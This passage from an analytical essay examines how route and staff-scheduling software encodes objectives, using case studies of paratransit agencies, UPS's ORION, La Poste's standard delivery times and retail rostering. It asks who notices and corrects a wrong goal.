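where *H* is the vans' total working time, *w* is the weight on riders' time from the van example, and *D*(*i*) is the gap between the pickup time rider *i* asked for and the one the schedule gives. The weight *v* puts a price, in van minutes, on each minute of that gap. The plan that kept Ortiz aboard for 90 minutes came from a model in which *w* and *v* were zero and there was no limit *R*.

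The agency has to choose *w*, *v*, *R* and the width of the windows. Adding up the ride times is also a choice, because a sum counts an extra hour for one rider the same as an extra minute for each of sixty. Federal rules limit these choices by barring agencies from ranking trips by purpose, so an agency cannot give a hospital visit more weight than a trip to the cinema.

Agencies settle the other questions differently. A service in Detroit's suburbs counted a van as on time if it came within 10 minutes of the scheduled pickup, early or late (Wallace, Tsai and colleagues, *SMART Operational Field Test Evaluation*, 1997). In Los Angeles a van could come up to 5 minutes early or 15 minutes late (Rahimi, Dessouky and colleagues, *A Task Decomposition Model for Dispatchers in Dynamic Scheduling of Demand*, 2000). The service in Washington, DC, can offer riders a pickup up to 45 minutes from the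 time they wanted (Chen, Rahman and colleagues, *Empowering MetroAccess Service with Nested Decomposition and Service Type Integration*, 2025). Vans that carry fewer people and have more slack in their schedules are more punctual but cost more, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Metro Mobility Enhancements Study* (2026), which calls the balance "a policy decision."

Even when an agency has settled its objective, it can't expect the best possible plan. Chen and colleagues cite one exact method that took four hours to solve a problem with 36 ride requests, and another whose largest solved problem had 144 trips. A big agency has thousands of trips a day, and it has to quote each caller a time before it knows who else will call. Commercial software has therefore mostly relied on *insertion*, which tries a new trip in each possible position in the existing routes and keeps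 the one that scores best on the objective without breaking a constraint. This is quick, but later bookings have to fit around routes shaped by earlier ones.

### The dispatchers of suburban Detroit

In 1995 and 1996 SMART, the transport authority for Detroit's suburbs, replaced its computer system, CARDS, with a product from the firm Trapeze that staff called Quo Vadis. With CARDS, the operators who took riders' calls decided which route and time suited each trip. Quo Vadis placed the trips itself. Dispatchers, who guided the drivers by radio during the day, received the finished schedules. SMART's experience is therefore a comparison of two computer systems, not of software with manual scheduling, and the people who lost a planning decision were mostly the operators.

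The University of Michigan evaluated the change. For the dispatchers' volume of *SMART Operational Field Test Evaluation*, Shaikh, Underwood and colleagues (1997) interviewed ten dispatchers during the changeover and eleven after everyone had used the new system for at least six months. Seven took part both times. They had worked at SMART for more than 14 years on average, and most had driven its vans.

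The dispatchers rated their tools from 1 (very favourable) to 7 (very unfavourable). CARDS scored 2.9 in the first round, while Quo Vadis scored 5.5 among the five who had used it. The paper map books scored best, at 2.4. Quo Vadis improved to 4.4 in the second round, but all but one of the dispatchers still preferred CARDS.

Their reasons were that the new system allowed too little time for boarding, getting off and driving, and refused trips they knew a van could make. It did not show how many wheelchairs were already on a bus, so operators overbooked buses. It also moved pickups by up to an hour without warning, and drivers often had to straighten out winding runs.

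Most of these complaints are about parameters and constraints. Too little boarding time means the value of *s* is wrong, and a refused trip suggests that a constraint is too strict. The complaint about moving pickups comes closest to questioning the objective, because it implies that the software should give some weight to a time already promised to a rider. But in the recorded complaints, no dispatcher named the quantity the software was minimizing or proposed a different one.

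Wallace and colleagues compared the schedules with actual trips. They sampled 705 trips from the summers of 1994, 1995 and 1996 and used regression to separate the effect of the software from differences in distance, stops and terminals. The dispatchers were right about the time allowances. Relative to their schedules, trips under Quo Vadis took about 3.5 minutes longer than trips under CARDS, mainly because Quo Vadis allowed too little time for dropping off other riders along the way.

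The same records give less support to their complaint about winding runs. Rides under Quo Vadis were about 2.7 minutes shorter, and vans stopped less often to collect other people during a ride. But drivers may have produced some of that improvement. The ride times came from sheets on which drivers recorded what they had done, including any straightening of the route, and Wallace and colleagues found signs that drivers changed the order of stops or took shorter routes when they were late. An evaluation like this can credit software with improvements that people make to its plans.

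The vans also seem to have carried more people. Tsai, Wallace and colleagues (1997), in the operations volume of *SMART Operational Field Test Evaluation*, estimated that Quo Vadis added 0.44 passengers per vehicle hour. The software probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The estimate rests largely on one terminal, Macomb, which got the software about a year before the others and was also gaining full-fare passengers from a new service called Job Express. The software explained only about one percent of the variation in most of the measures, and local tax votes in 1995 had shrunk the area SMART served.

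The refused trips are harder to judge. Wallace and colleagues welcomed the fact that operators could no longer "force" trips onto a schedule, because this guarded against badly built runs. The dispatchers saw riders turned away from vans that had room. Both views could be right, since an operator who squeezes in one more trip helps that caller but may make four other people late. Operators using CARDS weighed those interests during the call, a judgment that Quo Vadis replaced with a programmed limit.

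SMART's dispatchers could still find fault with a schedule. They found faults within months, and measurement confirmed at least one of them. When interviewers asked how to improve the job, dispatchers asked for more authority over the schedules, and several complained that managers were reluctant to deal with their concerns. The managers did know about the software's breakdowns and had ordered an upgrade. They also pointed out that staff had needed nearly a year to get used to CARDS.

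### Planning by hand with the software switched on

Paratransit companies sometimes keep planning by hand even when they have scheduling software. Rahimi and colleagues spent about thirty hours in the dispatch room of a Los Angeles paratransit company, which they call ABC. The company's software could build routes in advance and insert new trips during the day, but its staff used neither feature. An employee built the main routes by hand each night. Dispatchers placed the remaining trips, about 700 of the day's 1,600, during the day, and three dispatchers handled roughly 200 trips at a time.

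The dispatchers worked mostly from memory and their knowledge of the area. A computer map showed where every van was, but it could take 30 seconds to respond, so they ignored it when they were busy. Rahimi and colleagues describe the dispatchers' method of combining riders as a "tacit" heuristic, or rule of thumb. The researchers wrote down much of the dispatchers' work as a tree of goals and decisions, which they hoped would help train beginners.

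ABC's dispatchers had no written rule for dividing trips between the company's own drivers, who had to accept any trip, and independent van and taxi drivers, who could refuse. The company's contract rewarded it for filling its own drivers' vans first, but it also needed the independent drivers at busy times, and they would not stay without work. Dispatchers were trained to share out trips on an "equitable" basis, but nobody defined that in numbers. A program that minimized distance would have ignored this aim, and the company might not have noticed until the taxi drivers stopped responding.

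This is good evidence that people who plan by hand can serve purposes a model leaves out, but ABC's dispatchers could know something valuable about independent drivers and still use vans inefficiently. Rahimi and colleagues cite a simulation by Dessouky and Adam, based on data from Los Angeles companies, in which a computer method did better than the companies' own dispatching rules on both shared rides and punctuality.

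### Five percent in Minnesota

Metro Mobility, the paratransit service for Minneapolis and St Paul, hired two contractors, Laidlaw and Transit Team, to run its vans and build its routes. Both built their routes with Trapeze software. Gupta and colleagues took one day's schedule from each. Laidlaw's had 103 routes for 1,009 passengers, and Transit Team's had 110 routes for 1,534.

Gupta and colleagues then re-optimized the schedules. They rearranged the stops within each route, then moved or swapped passengers between pairs of routes. Every rider still had to travel within the permitted window around the time Trapeze had given. The new plans would have cut planned operating costs by 5 to 10 percent, or about $1 million to $2 million of the $19.5 million that Metro Mobility spent in 2004. They treat 5 percent as the conservative figure. The estimate is based on two days of plans, and no van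 drove the improved routes.

Probably no one at the contractors knew how large the saving was. Laidlaw's 103 routes form 5,253 pairs, too many for even a planner with thirty years of practice to search for passengers worth swapping. Staff might have known that particular routes were poor, but the study measured the waste, not what schedulers thought of it. Someone at Metro Mobility was at least curious, since its project administrator supported the research from the start.

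The contractors also had little reason to look for waste. Metro Mobility paid them by the hour and fined them if they carried fewer than 1.6 passengers an hour, but the fine was never more than 0.75 percent of the bill. In June 2005 Laidlaw carried 1.52 passengers an hour and billed for 17,099 hours. At the target rate it would have needed 16,193. Laidlaw received about $37,000 for the extra hours and was fined about $5,200. The difference was not all profit, because Laidlaw had to pay for wages and fuel in those hours. Both contractors' productivity also tended to fall when fewer people travelled. Gupta and colleagues do not accuse Laidlaw of padding its routes, but they argue that the contract made it possible to gain from doing so, which is enough to explain why a contractor might leave waste alone.

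Responsibility for the plans was also divided between Metro Mobility and its contractors. According to *Improving the efficiency of demand-responsive paratransit services* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2010), the agency required contractors to use approved software and set parameters to guide them. The contractors saw the routes that the software produced, but the agency controlled some of the numbers behind them.

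Eighteen years after the first study, consultants examined the same service again for MnDOT. Metro Mobility still used Trapeze and still left scheduling to its contractors, in what MnDOT calls a "hands-off relationship." The consultants found that inconsistent scheduling made the service less efficient and that Trapeze was setting the wrong pickup times for riders with appointments. They supplied a workaround for the pickup times and advised the agency to hire someone who understood both Trapeze and *run-cutting*, the work of dividing a day's service into vehicle shifts.

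The agency needed outsiders to tell it how to use its scheduling software, but this does not show that it had forgotten how to schedule. Contractors were already building the routes at the time of the 2008 study, and neither report shows that the agency's own staff had ever had the skill. The service was also not doing badly, since it had the lowest cost per trip of the six large agencies that the consultants compared.

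Metro Mobility also changed its goals. A task force in 2017 and 2018 had recommended more shared rides, but the Metropolitan Council, the regional government that runs the service, chose less sharing. It lowered its productivity goals so that vans would be more punctual, and MnDOT judges that the strategy worked. On-time pickups, which had been slightly below the 93 percent goal in 2024, reached 94.2 percent in early 2025. The council could decide that it had been asking for too much sharing without knowing how to build a route, as long as it saw the figures for lateness and cared about them.

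Metro Mobility may need to question its objectives further. In a survey that drew 2,584 responses, most riders were satisfied, but long ride times were among the things they rated worst. Yet in 2024 the agency met its target for ride times, with 95.7 percent of trips within the maximum time for their distance. If riders are unhappy with rides within the limit, the limit may be too generous. This evidence came from riders, and the agency could collect it regardless of what its schedulers remembered.

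### Washington and Boston

In Washington, Chen and colleagues worked with the software firm IT Curves to build a scheduling engine that used a new search method in place of the firm's insertion method. Challenger Transportation, which carries more than 23 percent of trips for the MetroAccess service, adopted the engine, and its costs fell by about 15 percent. Some of the researchers work for IT Curves, and the figure combines savings from better routes with savings from moving awkward trips to taxis and similar services. Still, it is stronger evidence of waste than the Minnesota estimate because it comes from actual van service.

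People in the trade knew the older software was crude. According to Chen and colleagues, commercial packages rely on decades-old shortcuts because these are fast and easy to program. But researchers and software firms are more likely than schedulers to know about the algorithms. A scheduler at Challenger could have seen a half-empty van, but would have needed a better plan for comparison to see that the whole day's plan cost 15 percent too much.

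MetroAccess also hands some trips to outside providers such as Uber. Uber has described the selection as random, with some regard to pickup times and trip lengths. Chen and colleagues criticize this as inefficient, and they are probably right about cost, since some trips fit into shared vans much better than others. They acknowledge that a random draw may seem fair to the providers. If MetroAccess chose it for that reason, its aim was like that of ABC's dispatchers, and an optimizer that compared only costs would remove that aim.

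Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, has also had to consider which trips to hand over. Gonzales and Sipetas (2019), in *Optimizing ADA Paratransit Operations with Taxi and Ride Share Programs*, proposed estimating each trip's *marginal cost*, the amount the agency would save by taking that trip off its vans. Their model forecast that assigning trips this way could cut total operating costs by 40 to 48 percent, a very large saving. The trade magazine METRO later gave the MBTA and the firm AlphaRoute an award for a routing tool. Roman (2025), in *Boston's MBTA, AlphaRoute Redefine Paratransit Efficiency with NDSP Optimization Breakthrough*, credits the tool with greater efficiency and lower costs, but an award notice is weak evidence of how much anyone saved.

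The van time that each rider adds is easy to miss by eye. Plan A uses 120 van minutes for three riders, an average of 40 each, but sending Ortiz by taxi would save only 10 minutes because the van has to pass Ortiz's stop anyway to fetch Bell and Chen. Under plan B, which gives Ortiz a short ride, the taxi would save 30 minutes. An agency that uses plan A and compares only van time would therefore see little reason to move Ortiz to a taxi. A scheduler who knew nothing about added van time might do so out of sympathy, which would help an agency that wanted to spare its riders long journeys.

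### Costs and productivity

If software had slowly made agencies worse at planning, their vans might have carried fewer riders per hour. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) reports that the average cost of a paratransit trip under the Americans with Disabilities Act rose from $13.76 in 1999 to $32.74 in 2012, while the number of trips grew from 68 million to 106 million a year. The cost of a trip is the cost of a van hour divided by the number of riders carried in that hour, so the increase could reflect fewer riders per hour, higher hourly costs, or both. If hourly costs had stayed the same, riders per hour would have had to fall by 58 percent. Wages, fuel and general inflation must account for a good part of the increase.

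Even if riders per hour did fall, that alone would not show poor planning. Demand may have thinned out, or agencies may have loosened their schedules on purpose, as the Metropolitan Council did.

Before-and-after studies of single agencies are more useful, but they often compare one scheduling package with another. In *An Evaluation of RouteMatch Software in the Billings, MT, Special Transit System*, Kack and Philip measured rides per hour and per mile and asked dispatchers and drivers what they thought. Billings had already been using a different package, Mobility Master. Like the study of SMART, theirs can help an agency choose software, but it has no period of manual scheduling as a baseline.

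### Where the dispatchers' knowledge came from

The argument about lost knowledge starts with the claim that people who plan by hand learn things the model omits. Paratransit dispatchers knew such things, but much of what they knew came from driving. SMART's dispatchers told interviewers that years on the road had taught them the area and the situations drivers meet. In Los Angeles, the people who coped best in busy periods had long experience of both driving and dispatching. People can still learn by driving when software builds the schedules. An agency could lose this knowledge by filling dispatch jobs with people who have never driven for it, with or without new software.

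The second link, that software ends the practice of planning, held for SMART's operators but not at ABC. These cases offer almost no evidence about the third, that the knowledge then disappears. Some complaints about poor skills are also older than the theory would suggest. Rahimi and colleagues quote an official request for a new training course, written when people still did much of the scheduling at most companies. The request cited "chronic and widespread deficiencies" among schedulers and dispatchers. Some of the skill that automation might have destroyed may therefore never have been common.

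There is somewhat more evidence on the fourth link, that bad objectives last longer as a result. Both studies of Metro Mobility found inefficient scheduling, but an hourly contract and hands-off management explain it even if schedulers lost no knowledge, and the council still changed its productivity goal. These two reports also come closest to following one agency over time, but neither set out to measure what its schedulers knew.

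Two of the eleven SMART dispatchers in the second round were fairly new and had only worked with Quo Vadis, while the other nine remembered CARDS. This allowed a small version of the right comparison, but Shaikh and colleagues do not report the two newcomers' answers separately, so readers cannot tell whether they noticed the same faults as the others.

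## What do parcel and postal routes show?

The paratransit studies contain little about how people chose the numbers in the scheduling software, but two delivery companies are better documented. At UPS, the American parcel carrier, engineers who set out to optimize drivers' routes discovered that the company had been wasting miles for years. At La Poste, the French postal service, managers plan postal workers' rounds with standard times that the company says it can no longer explain.

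### Routes that drivers could not use

UPS's routing software is ORION (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation). The main account of it is *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, by Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017). All five worked for UPS and wrote the paper in connection with an operations research prize, so it is a success story told by the system's builders, but they are frank about what went wrong.

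Since the 1970s, UPS's industrial engineers had arranged the streets of each small area into one continuous path, the *base route*, which stayed in use for two years or more. The engineers tried to keep travel short, reach businesses early in the day and avoid traffic. A planner at the local centre then divided the path among three to five vans. The base route didn't account for which streets had parcels that day or which parcels were promised by a certain hour, so UPS taught drivers to use their judgment. A driver would look at the first few packages in the van, work out an order, deliver them and repeat.

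ORION was supposed to find a cheap order for each van's 140 to 160 stops while keeping to the promised delivery times. Its first version did well in laboratory tests. A team then spent several months following its routes by car and decided that drivers could not use them. UPS halted the tests and gave the project 12 months to succeed or be shut down.

The routes followed no regular pattern from day to day and did not match how loaders had packed the van, so drivers would have lost time hunting for parcels. The software also scheduled some businesses' deliveries near the end of the day, when the driver was due to collect from them anyway, although those customers expected deliveries early. Regular routes had helped drivers with things nobody had put in the model, such as avoiding a school as the children came out. Many of the maps were also wrong.

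Apart from the map errors, the software had done what the engineers asked, but they had asked for the wrong thing. The routes had looked like savings on a screen, and the engineers discovered the mistake by driving them with people who knew what a normal delivery day was like.

### Learning what a good route was

After about a century of deliveries, UPS had many guidelines but few rules for what made a good route. Everyone from the project team to senior managers agreed that routes should be consistent, but nobody could define consistency unambiguously, and the arguments stalled the project. The team therefore built versions of a single route from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, by hand, using a program that let them choose the next customer and see the cost. They spent months on that route before adding a few others.

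This is good evidence that planning by hand teaches people things a model leaves out, and it comes from engineers who were trying to replace hand planning. It also shows that the existing planners could pass on little of that knowledge directly. The engineers had to plan routes by hand themselves to learn that the base route, which their first version had ignored, contained much of what drivers and customers needed.

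They put the base route into the model as a preferred range of positions for each customer. In simplified form, ORION looks for the route with the smallest value of

travel cost + waiting cost + lateness penalties + sum over customers of [*p*(*i*) × *E*(*i*) + *q*(*i*) × *F*(*i*)]

where *E*(*i*) is how many places customer *i* comes before the preferred range and *F*(*i*) how many places after it. The engineers took the first ranges from delivery records. If a driver who kept to the base route would reach a customer third on one day and tenth on another, the range might run from third to tenth.

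The software may place a customer outside the range, but this adds a penalty to the route's score. Suppose that *q* is 50 cents. Moving this customer to fourteenth place adds $2 to the score, so the software does it only if that saves more than $2 on the rest of the route. If *q* is 10 cents, a saving of 41 cents is enough. As with the weight on Ortiz's time, someone has to decide how much consistency is worth before the software can search for a route. Local planners can also adjust the ranges, for instance before Christmas, when vans are so full that drivers may need to stay close to the base route.

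The team handled safety the same way. The cheapest way down a busy street may be to zigzag between its two sides, but UPS trains drivers to finish one side before starting the other. The engineers added a penalty to a trip between two customers if it involved zigzagging or a left turn that would make an accident more likely.

In October 2007 the team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a simulated delivery run. Halfway through, the vice president stopped the ride and asked whether the company had for years been "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it." Holland and colleagues call the remark a turning point. It comes close to questioning an objective in the full sense, because it concerned what UPS rewarded and not just how well drivers did it. The team had already found that some of the company's long-standing performance measures worked against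 cheaper routes.

### Seven miles a day

Drivers had wasted miles by returning to the same neighbourhood and by following the base route on days when a small change would have shortened it. ORION's route was 30 miles shorter than the driver's in one example, but the average gain is much smaller. UPS expected to save 100 million miles a year, or about seven miles a day for each of its 55,000 American drivers. A driver making 150 stops would have had trouble noticing seven unnecessary miles. Managers would have learned little by comparing drivers if they all had similar habits, and they had no better plan to compare with until UPS built ORION.

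ORION cost $295 million to develop and deploy. By the end of 2015 it had saved $320 million, and UPS expected savings of $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver used it. A finance group with no stake in the project checked the figures, but it was still part of UPS. Some of the savings may also have come from the preparation for the software. Before a local centre received it, staff had to correct the maps, check the base routes and update old work measurements, and any of these could have saved miles on its own.

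Centres kept improving in their second year with ORION. Its routes gave planners a better idea of how long each driver would need, which helped them divide the parcels among the vans. Planners also saw how the base route affected ORION's results and used this to draw better base routes.

People became better planners by working with the software, which is the opposite of skill erosion. But they were still planning, because ORION chose only the order of stops and left them to draw the base routes and assign parcels to vans. That let them change their plan in the morning and see what the software did with it. By 2017 UPS was working on software to assign the parcels as well. If that software leaves planners with less to decide, they will have fewer chances to learn this way.

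### What drivers could change

Holland and colleagues admit that ORION misses things a person would easily notice, and that some drivers can do better. UPS gave staff a key that sent a puzzling route, with a question or complaint, to its operations researchers. The researchers replied and used the messages to find data errors and improve the algorithm.

TDU's *Meet ORION* (2014) is more critical. TDU is a reform group within the Teamsters, the union that represents UPS drivers. Drivers told TDU that ORION had directed them across a divided road and the wrong way down a one-way street. TDU added that on some routes, a driver had to deliver bulky items early to make room to move inside the van. Drivers could depart from ORION's order, but UPS's target was for them to follow it 85 percent of the time. According to TDU, managers called in and harassed those who fell short.

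TDU advised drivers who received a senseless instruction to refer it to a manager, work as directed and record it in their own logbooks. A driver who took this advice would knowingly deliver a bad route. UPS's figures would show that the driver followed ORION but not that the driver objected, which would be recorded in the logbook. Any adherence target has this weakness, because it counts a driver's good and bad corrections alike as failures to comply.

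TDU was in dispute with UPS and wrote early in the rollout, when only about 7,000 drivers had used ORION. Corrected maps could have fixed some of the faults it listed. TDU also predicted that the software could never account for traffic, but UPS has since announced a version that recalculates routes during the day as traffic, pickups and orders change.

It is unclear how much freedom drivers have in 2026. The 85 percent target is nearly 13 years old, and recalculation may have changed how drivers work. It may give them less reason to depart from a route that already allows for a traffic jam, but it may also make it harder for them to keep to their own plans for the afternoon. At first, drivers had enough independence to worry the company. Jack Levis, one of ORION's developers, told WhereNext, a publication of the mapping company Esri, that deployment took about twice the effort of building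 the system, because UPS had to get 50,000 drivers to use it.

### Rounds without a stopwatch

Each French postal worker has a round and must normally deliver all of the day's mail before finishing. Until the early 2000s, La Poste set the length of a round by sending out a *verifier*, who timed it with a stopwatch and then lengthened or shortened it to fit the working day. Many verifiers were former postal workers. Postal workers often disputed the timings, while managers suspected the verifiers of being too kind.

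La Poste now calculates the time instead. In *Le caché de La Poste*, the sociologist Jounin (2017) traced the change through national and union archives and interviews with six current or former national managers. He also did fieldwork in about a dozen delivery centres. He compares the new method to a doctor estimating a child's weight from what the parents say about its meals, without weighing the child.

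The calculation is roughly

*T* = sum of *d*/*v* + sum of *a* + sum of *r*

where *d* is the length of each stretch of street and *v* the standard speed for it, *a* is the standard time for stopping at each address, and *r* is the standard time for delivering each item. Local managers extend the round until *T* fills the working day. ORION's search is far more elaborate, but La Poste's method depends just as much on its parameters. Christophe Bouillon, a member of the French parliament, raised the objections of postal workers in Normandy to a program called GéoRoute, which, according to Bouillon, in *Logiciel GéoRoute et pause méridienne à La Poste*, La Poste presented as a way to optimize rounds.

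The standard times and speeds are stated to two decimal places, but the 1994 study behind them does not give the number of rounds timed, how much the timings varied or how its engineers turned them into a single figure. Under these standards, a postal worker on a bicycle rides at 6.19 kilometres an hour where there are 4.6 to 6 delivery points per 100 metres, and a car travels at 7.32. A driver spends 52.37 hundredths of a minute, or about 31 seconds, at an address with three to nine letterboxes, plus the time to deliver the letters. The engineers followed moped rounds by car and marked those results as only indicative.

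Small errors add up over a round. If a driver visits 200 addresses of this kind and needs 10 percent longer at each than the software calculates, the round takes an extra ten and a half minutes. Because managers have already filled the day, the driver has no spare time to cover the difference.

### Figures made for the accounts

La Poste's managers once doubted that this method could work. In 1972 they warned that overly precise delivery standards would lead to "paralysing rigidity." A 1983 internal study of 1,620 rounds found that a round's duration depended mainly on its length and on the number of addresses and letterboxes. The relation between duration and length was not linear, so managers could not cut a round into pieces, time each piece and add up the results. According to the study, an earlier attempt to split the work into small tasks was also flawed because it had left out contact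 with customers. In 1987 La Poste was still writing that local differences made a universal method almost unworkable.

La Poste produced the 1994 figures to calculate the cost of delivering a letter. A 1990 reform had required it to work out the cost of each of its products, so that regulators could check that it was not using its monopoly on letters to subsidize services open to competition. Engineers timed rounds from 20 offices over a few weeks in the winter of 1993–94 to get the speeds and stopping times they needed for the calculation.

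An average can be accurate enough for the accounts but quite wrong for an individual worker. Suppose a hilly round takes seven hours, a flat one takes five, and the standard times allow six hours for each. The total of 12 hours is correct, so the accounts are unaffected. But if managers treat both rounds as a full six-hour day, the postal worker on the hilly round finishes an hour late every day.

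La Poste's 1999 manual for planners described the standard times as only indicative, but its 2005 manual made them the basis of every round. Between the two manuals, France introduced a 35-hour working week, which forced La Poste to redraw all its rounds at once, and managers began to expect less mail. Mail volume later fell by about a third, from 18 billion items in 2000. A manager who had run modelling at headquarters told Jounin that, under these pressures, the idea of skipping the walk along each round no longer seemed so stupid. As the verifiers retired, La Poste replaced them with "organizers," preferably logistics engineers.

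At La Poste, the software, or at least the method built into it, ended a practice that had taught people about the work. Organizers can now redraw a round without seeing the hills and badly numbered houses that verifiers saw. But La Poste can still time the work. It has continued to time samples of rounds, and in 2010 its economists published a study that distinguished more kinds of mail than the 1994 figures did. La Poste used the new timings to update its accounts but did not change the workload standards.

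### Five weeks on a round

For a 2021 book that shares its title with the article, Jounin took a job as a postal worker without telling La Poste that he was a sociologist. According to *Going postal*, Vezinat's (2023) review of the book, he started a week before managers reorganized the office and stayed for five weeks. After the reorganization, he began at about 6:30 a.m., took no break and finished one and a half to three hours late. He could not keep up even though he cut corners, for instance by not ringing the bell when he had a registered letter.

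Jounin, a beginner, could not complete the round in the calculated time, and neither could the worker who normally did it. When Jounin raised the problem with the organizer, the organizer replied that it was up to him to do better.

Vezinat questions how much one centre can show. In five weeks Jounin happened to see both a reorganization and a visit by a labour inspector, though many postal workers go years without meeting an inspector. When he returned a year later, he found that the effects of the reorganization had faded, so those five weeks may have been unusually bad. This criticism makes his overruns weaker evidence of what is normal at La Poste, but it hardly affects his history of the standard times, which he took from archives.

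Vezinat also doubts that managers meant to cause the harm. The book suggests they may overload rounds to demoralize staff and make them leave, but Vezinat thinks forgetfulness and poor long-term planning could explain the same facts. Jounin had already been more cautious in a 2022 interview with Contretemps, *Rendre visible la violence managériale*, where he said he could not be certain that La Poste worsened conditions on purpose. He pointed out that no investigating judge had searched its managers' files, as judges had at France Télécom, the former state telephone company.

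The inspector at Jounin's centre asked for the actual start and end times of shifts, because the existing records made it impossible to check overtime. Postal workers ordinarily get no pay for the extra hours. Managers treat the calculated standard time as the true length of the round, so they take a late finish as a sign that the worker is slow. This makes the standard times very hard to disprove from inside a delivery centre, because late finishes are the main evidence against them.

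### Asking for the documents

From 2011, La Poste's health and safety committees had the same powers as those in private companies, including the right to bring in outside experts. They began to ask where the standard times came from. Jounin reports that since 2015 several courts have ordered La Poste to hand over the documents that justify these times, and some have forbidden it to cut rounds until it does. La Poste replied that it had lost all of the documents except a few incomplete papers. In 2017 its lawyer argued before a Paris court that much of the raw data did not exist.

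In the Contretemps interview, Jounin said he was inclined to believe that La Poste had lost the studies, though some people think it is hiding them. He reasoned that the missing papers had blocked several reorganizations and that the company had apparently never imagined anyone would ask for them.

The courts have not always sided with the workers. In 2020 a lower court ordered La Poste to give experts its documents on how it allots rounds, but the Cour d'appel de Versailles (2020) overturned at least part of that judgment in September. La Poste has also been under formal investigation for concealed work, the French offence of hiding employees' hours or jobs from the authorities. This accusation does not establish that the standard times are too short.

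La Poste promised talks on the standard times in 2007, but the main figures stayed the same. It made a similar promise in 2017. Complaints about workload have continued. In *Conditions de travail et droits syndicaux des salariés de La Poste*, a question to the labour minister, the left-wing member of parliament Carrière (2026) claims that job cuts sometimes lengthen the remaining rounds by nearly two hours, but gives no measurements.

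The postal union CGT FAPT's leaflet *Horaires Variables ou individualisées attention, danger !* (2026) attacks a plan for flexible hours with a time clock. As the union describes the plan, workers could take extra hours as time off on quieter days, but managers would still decide which extra hours were justified. The union has reason to worry about that, but a clock could supply the record that the inspector could not find. If the clock showed that a round ran an hour over no matter who worked it, managers would find it hard to keep blaming slow workers.

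### Who knew, and who could act on it

| | UPS | La Poste |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the knowledge | Engineers knew the base routes and drivers knew the day's work, but nobody knew how many miles they wasted | Postal workers knew how long their rounds took, and verifiers had known how to time them |
| Who could change the model | The project team, with some settings left to local planners | Headquarters; local managers could not see how the model worked |
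| Whether anyone recorded the reasons | The team published its reasons for the main limits and penalties, but UPS keeps the algorithm secret | An incomplete study survives, and La Poste says it has lost the rest |
| Who paid for an error | Mostly UPS, in miles and wages | Mostly postal workers, in unpaid time |

The last row may explain more than the others. Holland and colleagues calculate that one unproductive minute a day for every driver would cost UPS $15 million a year. Bad routes cost UPS money, so it had good reason to find out what was wrong with them. If La Poste's standard times are a minute too short, the postal worker usually makes up the minute, and the company's accounts look slightly better.

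UPS had never been able to see the waste in its routes. Knowing how to plan by hand had not kept the company from planning badly, and may even have helped hide the problem, since everyone had learned the same base routes. Some drivers may also have known that the routes were wasteful but seen no point in saying so while managers rewarded them for following those routes.

Building the software led UPS to question its methods. But the people who learned the most were a small team who spent months making routes by hand, and their experience does not pass automatically to those who only receive the results. UPS had already given up a skill it later needed. It was a pioneer of digital maps in the early 1990s, closed that business in 1995 to concentrate on parcels, and had to build up its own map data again about 15 years later for ORION.

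La Poste has lost the evidence for its standard times and the verifiers who checked rounds on foot. But lost knowledge does not explain why the standard times have lasted. Postal workers noticed the problem, explained it and went on strike over it, and their committees took it to court. Local managers were in a weaker position because headquarters had given them a result without the means to examine it. Ignorance may explain some of what they told their staff, but it cannot explain why headquarters did not use the newer timings it had.

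Headquarters could have left the figures alone because higher standard times would mean more rounds and more wages. Higher times could also unsettle the rules for postal prices, because the regulator relies on the same conventions to work out what letters and parcels cost. Headquarters could have acted for either reason without wishing to harm postal workers. The missing evidence would not be especially hard to replace, since the original study took a few weeks and covered 20 offices.

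## Who notices when staff-scheduling software pursues the wrong goal?

La Poste's postal workers could see that their rounds were too long, but headquarters decided how long a round should take. With staff rosters, too, the people who see a problem often lack the authority to fix it. The American clothing chain Gap and Netherlands Railways both changed their schedules after listening to people who worked those schedules, and researchers recorded the results.

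### From a sales forecast to a shift

*The Stable Scheduling Study* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a large retailer usually makes a roster. To plan week 20, the finance department looks up a store's sales or customer traffic in week 20 of the previous year. One formula adjusts that number for weather and business trends, and a second converts it into hours of work. Software then assigns the hours to full-time staff first and gives part-time staff what is left, at times they have said they are available.

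Retailers and software firms keep their formulas secret, but a simple version would look for the roster with the smallest value of

sum over all shifts of (hourly wage × length of shift)

where the number of people working in each hour *h* must be at least *F*(*h*)/*k*. Here *F*(*h*) is the sales forecast for that hour and *k* is the amount that one worker should be able to sell.

The wage bill is a proxy for profit. It leaves out the sale lost when a customer leaves because nobody could find the right size, and the cost of replacing an assistant who quits. It also leaves out the assistant's sleep and childcare, which matter even if they never affect profit. Payroll is easy to count every week, but these other effects are hard to measure.

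The forecast can hide the mistake because it is based on sales that the cuts in hours have already reduced. Suppose that a store sells $12,500 a week with 100 hours of work, and that the formula allows one hour for every $125 of expected sales. Head office cuts the result by 5 percent every year to meet its profit target. If each 1 percent cut in hours reduces sales by 0.4 percent, the store sells $12,250 a week in the first year. The next forecast starts from that figure, so the formula allows 98 hours and head office cuts them to about 93. Hours eventually settle near 92 and sales near $12,100.

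If the store pays $12 an hour and earns 40 cents before wages on each dollar of sales, it gives up about $160 a week to save $97 in wages. Yet from the second year on, each forecast is within one percent of actual sales, so the software appears to work well. Williams and colleagues believe that real retailers get caught in this loop because they use last year's depressed sales to set this year's hours.

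### What retailers lose by having too few staff

A retailer has to count the people who come in to know how many leave without buying. Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan (2015), in *Estimating the Impact of Understaffing on Lost Sales and Profitability*, used a year of hourly records from 41 stores of a women's clothing chain that had visitor counters at its doors. They estimated how many staff the stores normally used for a given number of customers, and called a store understaffed in any hour when it had fewer. The stores were understaffed about 65 percent of the time in the three busiest hours of the day, by an average of 2.3 people. A smaller share of visitors bought something in those hours.

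The researchers then estimated what the chain would gain in its busiest hours by ending the shortage:

| What the store can do | Gain in sales | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee traffic perfectly and change staffing every hour | 8.56% | 7.02% |
| Foresee traffic perfectly, with shifts of at least two hours | 4.80% | 3.50% |
| Foresee traffic perfectly, with shifts of at least four hours | 0.98% | 0.76% |

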